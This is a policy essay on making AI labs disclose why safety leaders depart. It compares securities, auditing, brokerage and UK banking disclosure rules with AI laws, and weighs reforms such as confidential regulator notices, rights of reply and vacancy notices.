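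The job candidate can improve the estimate most easily. Future colleagues may not be free to explain why the head of safety left, but they can often say who does that job now and whether that person has ever delayed a release. If nobody at the lab can name the replacement several months later, that is more informative than the announcement.

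## Whether labs should have to explain departures

Outsiders would have less to guess about if labs had to say why their leaders leave. Listed companies in the United States must already report departures, but they rarely have to give a reason.

### What listed companies must report

Under Item 5.02 of Form 8-K, a company has four business days to report that a director or top officer is leaving. It never has to say why an officer is leaving. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must briefly describe the circumstances and send the director a copy. The director may reply with a letter disputing that account, and the company must file the letter within two business days of receiving it, as Eckstein and Granov explain.

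Nvidia's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) is typical of notices about directors. Persis Drell resigned from the board on January 20, and the company reported it on January 23. Nvidia wrote that Drell had left "to pursue a new professional opportunity" and not because of any disagreement. When there is no disagreement, a company has to report only the resignation and its date, so Nvidia could have omitted both statements. Readers could later check whether Drell had taken a new post, but not whether there had been a disagreement.

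The rules on timing are stricter. Under SEC staff guidance (2017), the four days begin when someone gives notice of a decision to leave, even if the notice is oral or conditional. WilmerHale's *Keeping Current with Form 8-K* (2024) notes that a company may delay reporting a new officer's appointment in limited circumstances. But it still has to report the old officer's exit on time, under further SEC guidance reproduced in PwC's *Section 217 Item 5.02*.

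A company must also file a notice if its chief operating officer loses the duties but keeps the title and salary. A similar rule for safety posts would have covered OpenAI's unannounced transfer of Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, in July 2024.

Outsiders learn very little when a company reports no disagreement. In Eckstein and Granov's sample, only four of 3,825 resignation notices mentioned one. Suppose that 20% of those resignations, or 765, really did arise from a disagreement (an invented figure). Then:

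unreported disagreements = 765 − 4 = 761

probability of a disagreement when the notice mentions none = 761 ÷ 3,821 ≈ 19.9%

An outsider who put the probability at 20% before reading the notice should put it at 19.9% afterwards.

Even the four notices that mentioned a disagreement, which covered 12 directors, varied in usefulness. When Steven Shulman left Walgreens in 2022, he wrote that the company did not count him as an independent director and had therefore kept him out of several board meetings. Four directors who left the laboratory supplier Bio-Rad in 2017 cited only disagreements about executive personnel and corporate governance. None of the four used the right of reply to add details.

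Companies have little to fear from not reporting a disagreement. In 2006 Thomas Perkins quit the board of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard in protest at its decision to ask another director to resign after an investigation into leaks. The company did not report this disagreement. The SEC decided that it should have, because the dispute over how the board handled the matter concerned the company's policies or practices, but only ordered Hewlett-Packard not to break the rule again. Eckstein and Granov found few other cases in which the SEC had enforced the requirement.

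Directors may also have legal reasons to leave quietly. In two Delaware cases in 2013, *Puda Coal* and *Fuqi*, judges indicated that directors who resign from a troubled company could be personally liable for abandoning their duties. Eckstein and Granov want legislators to protect directors who resign in good faith to alert shareholders.

### Which labs the rule covers

Anthropic came under these rules when it listed in November 2026. It must now report the departure of its chief executive, its president or its heads of finance, accounting and operations. The rule also covers "named executive officers", the executives whose pay a company must disclose in detail, who are chosen largely by how much they earn. A head of safety is covered only if they are a named executive officer. The resignations of Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon would almost certainly not have required a notice.

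Outsiders get much more detail about other matters, such as executives' stock trades. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported in *SEC Form 4* (Rao, 2026) that on November 27 he used stock options to buy 830,000 shares at $1.299 each and sold them all for about $75 million. If he resigned, Anthropic would have to report it but would not have to say why.

The stricter rule for directors could matter more at Anthropic than at most companies. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. If one of those directors resigned over a disagreement about safety policy, Anthropic would have to describe the disagreement. But Item 5.02 does not cover the trustees who choose those directors. Shortly before the listing, *Anthropic's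 corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted that the trust's governing agreement was not public and that the trust did not have to make public filings about it.

Eckstein and Granov argue that disclosure works because it leads investors to pressure managers. But a company that Anthropic's co-founders control holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters, so other shareholders who learned of such a disagreement could do little except complain or sell.

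SpaceX, which owns xAI, began trading in mid-June 2026, as MSCI's *Private Company Insights* (2026) noted. By then all of xAI's founders except Elon Musk had left. Even if SpaceX had listed earlier, it probably would not have had to report their departures, because under the SEC's guidance a parent company reports changes among its own directors and principal officers, not those of its subsidiaries. So Alphabet does not have to report the departure of a safety leader at Google DeepMind unless that person is also a director or principal officer of Alphabet.

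OpenAI submitted a confidential draft of its listing documents in June without deciding when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Submitting a draft does not by itself require a company to file Form 8-K notices. Even after listing, OpenAI would have to report the departure of a chief operating officer, but probably not that of a head of safety.

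### What AI rules add

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI were written for the companies that build the most capable models, but none of them requires a lab to say why a leader left.

| Rule | Serious incidents | Whistleblowers | Changes in safety oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Report to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Protects staff who manage critical safety risks when they report serious dangers or violations to officials or certain colleagues | Publish material changes to the safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days |
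| RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Report to a state office within 72 hours | Leaves protection to New York's general labour law | Publish material changes to the safety framework, with a justification |
| EU code of practice, which labs sign voluntarily | Report to the EU's AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Signatories promise not to retaliate against staff who take concerns to the AI Office | Send the AI Office each updated safety framework, with an explanation of what changed and why |

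A safety framework is a lab's published account of how it tests for and manages severe risks. If a lab's framework gave a committee the power to stop a release, abolishing that committee would probably be a material change that California requires the lab to justify, but the departure of the committee's head would not be. The EU code goes further, since signatories must set out who is responsible for overseeing, managing and checking severe risks. But the AI Office sees more of this than the public does, and Meta has not signed the code.

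SB 53 may give labs a small reason to stay silent about departures. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a lab manages it. A lab might break the law by falsely saying that a departure had nothing to do with its handling of catastrophic risk, and it could avoid that by saying nothing.

SB 53's whistleblower protection is also narrow. It covers employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so someone like Coxon, who trained models, would have to rely on more general laws. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but does not give employees a right to explain publicly why they resigned.

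OpenAI has further duties because it began as a charity. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set terms for its conversion to a more conventional company. A safety and security committee of OpenAI's controlling non-profit kept the power to halt a release, and OpenAI agreed to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. These terms help preserve authority over safety at the top of the organisation, but they do not require OpenAI to explain why it dismissed three members of its safety team a year later.

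### How auditors, brokers and bankers explain exits

Regulators in other fields already require more information when someone leaves a sensitive post. Their rules differ mainly in who sees the explanation and whether the person leaving can respond to it.

| | Auditors of US-listed companies | US brokers | Senior managers at UK banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The company | The brokerage firm | The bank |
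| What it must state | Whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it, and any serious disagreement in roughly the past two years | Whether the broker left voluntarily, and an explanation if the firm discharged them or permitted them to resign | Any dismissal, suspension, resignation under investigation or other doubt about the person's fitness |
| Who sees it | The SEC and the public | The industry regulator, and partly the public | The regulators |
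| The leaver's answer | A public letter stating whether the auditor agrees | A copy of the notice, and a chance to comment on some disclosures | No public reply |

When an auditor leaves, a company must report any disagreement over accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that the auditor would have mentioned in its report if it had not been resolved. The company must also disclose certain warnings from the auditor, including that the auditor could no longer rely on what managers told it. A company with nothing of this kind to report does not have to explain the change.

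Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of the server maker Super Micro Computer on October 24, 2024. On October 30, the last day allowed, the company disclosed the resignation and said Ernst & Young was no longer willing to rely on what managers and the board's audit committee had told it. The shares fell by about a third that day. In December, a special committee of the board said it had found no misconduct by managers and that the facts did not support the auditor's conclusions.

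Investors therefore had a specific reason within a week but still had to decide whom to believe. Ernst & Young may have been honest about its reason but wrong about the managers. The special committee had seen the evidence, but its members sat on the company's board. Even so, investors were much better informed than OpenAI's employees in November 2023, who had no examples of what Sam Altman was supposed to have misrepresented.

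An auditor also has stronger reasons to speak than a head of safety. It signs a public opinion on the accounts, and investors can sue it if that opinion is badly wrong. Its next client is unlikely to hold a justified warning against it. A head of safety usually signs nothing comparable, and may be looking for work at one of the few other labs.

An American brokerage firm must file a Form U5 within 30 days when a registered broker leaves. The form has a separate category for people whom the firm permitted to resign, so that a negotiated resignation does not look voluntary. Firms must also answer specific questions, such as whether the broker was under internal review for fraud. The industry's regulator, FINRA, tells firms to give enough detail for a reasonable person to understand what happened.

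Specific questions do not guarantee honest answers. In 2016, former Wells Fargo employees said that after they objected to the opening of sham customer accounts, the bank punished them by putting damaging remarks on their forms, which are meant to protect investors.

The threat of lawsuits can discourage a firm from making false accusations, but it can also make the firm too vague about real misconduct. In 2007 New York's highest court chose to protect candour, ruling that a broker cannot sue a firm for defamation over statements, even malicious ones, on the form it files when the broker leaves. Firms in New York can therefore write more freely, but a falsely accused broker has to seek a correction through arbitration or rely on FINRA to discipline the firm. Many other states protect only statements made in good faith.

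Banks in the United Kingdom must notify regulators when a senior manager leaves, and must warn them promptly if the notice will contain bad news about the person. The public register shows that someone no longer holds the post, but not why. Banks must also keep a document for each senior manager setting out their responsibilities. If the manager leaves, the bank must take reasonable steps to give the successor the information they need to take over.

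Confidentiality does not ensure honesty either. In 2019 Barclays wrote to its regulator that its chief executive, Jes Staley, did not have a close relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The regulator later obtained emails showing that they had been close. Staley left in 2021, and in 2023 the regulator banned him from senior posts in finance for approving a misleading letter. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. A bank could be just as misleading in a departure notice, though this letter was not one. The public could not have corrected Barclays's account, because it had neither the letter nor the emails.

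These cases suggest that reports are more useful when someone can check them, either because the person leaving gives a separate account or because a regulator can obtain the records. The cases do not show how often the explanations are true.

### Requiring a public reason

The simplest reform would be to make every lab publish the reason when a senior leader or head of safety leaves. Eckstein and Granov propose a similar rule for listed companies. They want the SEC to require companies to disclose why a director resigned and state explicitly whether the resignation involved a disagreement, and to apply the same rules to senior officers.

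A rule requiring labs to explain departures could easily produce more of the harmless, unverifiable reasons that *Do Independent Directors Tell the Truth, the Whole Truth* found directors already give. A lab could comply by writing that its head of safety was leaving for a new opportunity, which could be said of anyone who leaves a job.

Eckstein and Granov propose requiring the person leaving to sign the company's explanation or file a different one. Regulators could punish both sides if they left out something important. That would make it harder for a lab to invent a reason by itself, but the two sides could still agree on a bland one. It could also discourage someone who had signed a false explanation from telling the truth later. Eckstein and Granov suggest rewards or lighter penalties for people who come forward.

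Penalties would need to be large to deter a wealthy lab that considered only the money:

probability of discovery × penalty > benefit of concealment

Suppose giving a false reason for a departure saves a lab $50 million by keeping investors and customers calm, and regulators uncover one false reason in ten. To deter the lab, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million. These figures are invented, but SB 53's maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation. Penalties on individuals could work better, because an executive who signs a false notice might care more about being banned from the industry than about a fine the lab pays.

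Publishing the reasons for a departure could also violate privacy and prompt defamation suits, the risks that led the SEC to drop its own proposal in 2004. Legislators could protect good-faith statements from such suits, but the Wells Fargo complaints are a reason not to protect malicious ones.

A board might also put off a necessary dismissal because it does not want to defend its reasons in public. If a rule had required OpenAI's directors to explain a dismissal publicly in 2023, they might have investigated their complaints about Altman properly. They might equally have done nothing, or told Altman about their concerns and given him time to organise against them.

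If the directors had had four business days after November 17 to explain Altman's firing publicly, the Thanksgiving holiday would have put the deadline on November 24. They agreed to reinstate him on November 21, so the explanation could have come too late to influence the employees who threatened to resign.

### A confidential notice to a regulator

A lab could send its reasons to a regulator instead of publishing them, as British banks do. That would protect people's privacy and reduce the risk of a defamation suit. A board could also give a fuller account than it would publish, including allegations it had not finished checking, as long as it labeled them unproven.

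Specific questions would be more useful than a blank space for the reason. The questions could cover whether the person had objected in writing to a safety decision in the past year, whether they were under investigation, whether they could delay a release, and who now has that power. Someone leaving because of illness could answer them all without mentioning the illness. A regulator could check most of the answers against emails, meeting records and the lab's own procedures.

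Labs might worry about leaks, especially if a notice described a weakness in an unreleased model. When labs publish documents, SB 53 already lets them redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Departure notices could follow the same rule.

The SEC's rules on serious cyberattacks offer a stricter model for delaying public notices. A company may postpone its report only if the US Attorney General determines that publishing it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The four-day deadline still applies while a request is pending, so a company cannot gain time merely by claiming that its information is sensitive. Labs could likewise be required to persuade an official before postponing a public notice.

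Deciding who should receive these explanations would be difficult. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 but is also suing OpenAI, so the company's lawyers would have good reason to put as little as possible in any notice. New York's new AI office could receive the notices, or a federal agency could if Congress authorized it. An embedded assessor could check the explanations sooner, but is a poor substitute for a regulator because labs can end the arrangement.

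Most outsiders would still not know why a particular person had left. But a regulator could help them estimate how often such exits follow a dispute by publishing totals, such as how many heads of safety had left in the past three years and how many of them had first objected to a safety decision. Because there are only about a dozen labs, the regulator would need to combine several years of data so that readers could not identify individuals.

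### A right of reply

Labs could be required to send each departing safety leader a copy of whatever they tell the public or a regulator about the exit, and to publish or forward the leader's response. That response could expose a misleading statement without a regulator having to investigate first. As with departing auditors, it would come from someone who knew the facts and did not have to accept the lab's version.

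Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni responded on X to OpenAI's accusation about a week after news of their dismissal. A right of reply would have required OpenAI to attach their account to its own, so readers would have seen from the start that Wang's case differed from the other two.

The reply would need legal protection, or a lab could discourage it by threatening to sue. Eckstein and Granov point out that companies can sue people for defamation if they make false accusations as they leave. They see these suits as a useful safeguard against bad faith, but warn that the suits could also deter honest critics. A law could require the company to prove that the person knew the accusation was false or did not care whether it was true.

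People who leave may rarely use the right to answer a notice about their departure. The directors who left Bio-Rad had this right and added nothing, probably for some of the same reasons that keep other directors quiet. A safety researcher who hopes to work at another lab may also prefer not to contradict a former employer. Outsiders should therefore not treat silence as proof that the person agrees with the notice.

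### Limits on exit agreements

A right of reply would be of little use to someone who had promised not to criticise the lab. An SEC rule bars companies, including private ones, from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency. SB 53 adds similar protection for some reports about catastrophic risk. Neither rule stops a lab from paying a departing employee not to criticise its safety work in public.

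In June 2024, a group of whistleblowers including Daniel Kokotajlo asked AI companies to stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise such concerns with a company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. A law against making or enforcing such agreements would prevent a repeat of OpenAI's exit agreements, and would cover labs that had promised nothing.

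Such a law need not allow people to publish a model's design or the details of a security flaw. Legislators could ban non-disparagement agreements where safety is concerned and leave most confidentiality agreements in force. Former employees could then give a warning but might be unable to give the evidence for it in public, as at OpenAI after May 2024. They would need a regulator or assessor who could hear the evidence in private.

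The ban would reduce settlements for some departing employees, because a lab may pay someone with a weak legal claim more in exchange for a promise to keep quiet. But when the silence concerns a dangerous model, the public also bears the risk, and neither party to the settlement has to take that into account.

### Notice of vacancies and closed teams

A rule could also require labs to report changes to a safety post without saying anything about the person who held it. A lab would have four business days to report that the post was vacant, who was doing the work in the meantime and who could now delay a release. It would file another notice when it filled or abolished the post, or closed a safety team.

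Announcing who left and who took over their duties, without saying why, would avoid most of the objections to publishing reasons. A lab could say that its head of testing has left and that the research director now approves releases without revealing an illness or accusing anyone of misconduct. Because the notice describes who holds authority at the lab rather than anyone's motives, a regulator or assessor could check it by asking to see who signed the next release decision.

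If labs had to give notice of leadership changes, outsiders would have learned much sooner of several at OpenAI, including Mądry's transfer and the exit of his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, from the same post. When Johannes Heidecke left in July 2026, a notice could have made clear who had the final say on releases after OpenAI merged its safety and research groups.

A lab might try to escape the duty by changing job titles. To guard against this, the rule could define the posts by what people do, following the SEC's approach to a chief operating officer who keeps the title but loses the duties. It could apply to anyone who leads testing for catastrophic risks, controls the safety team's computing power or can stop a release. If nobody at a lab had the power to stop a release, the lab would have to say so.

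Rivals could also use the notices to find people to recruit. They probably already know most of the leading safety researchers, but a lab could limit this risk by giving an interim leader's name to the regulator and publishing only the title. The notice should still be due within four days, even though that may be too short to settle a permanent arrangement after a sudden exit. Outsiders should be told if a lab does not yet know who can stop its next release.
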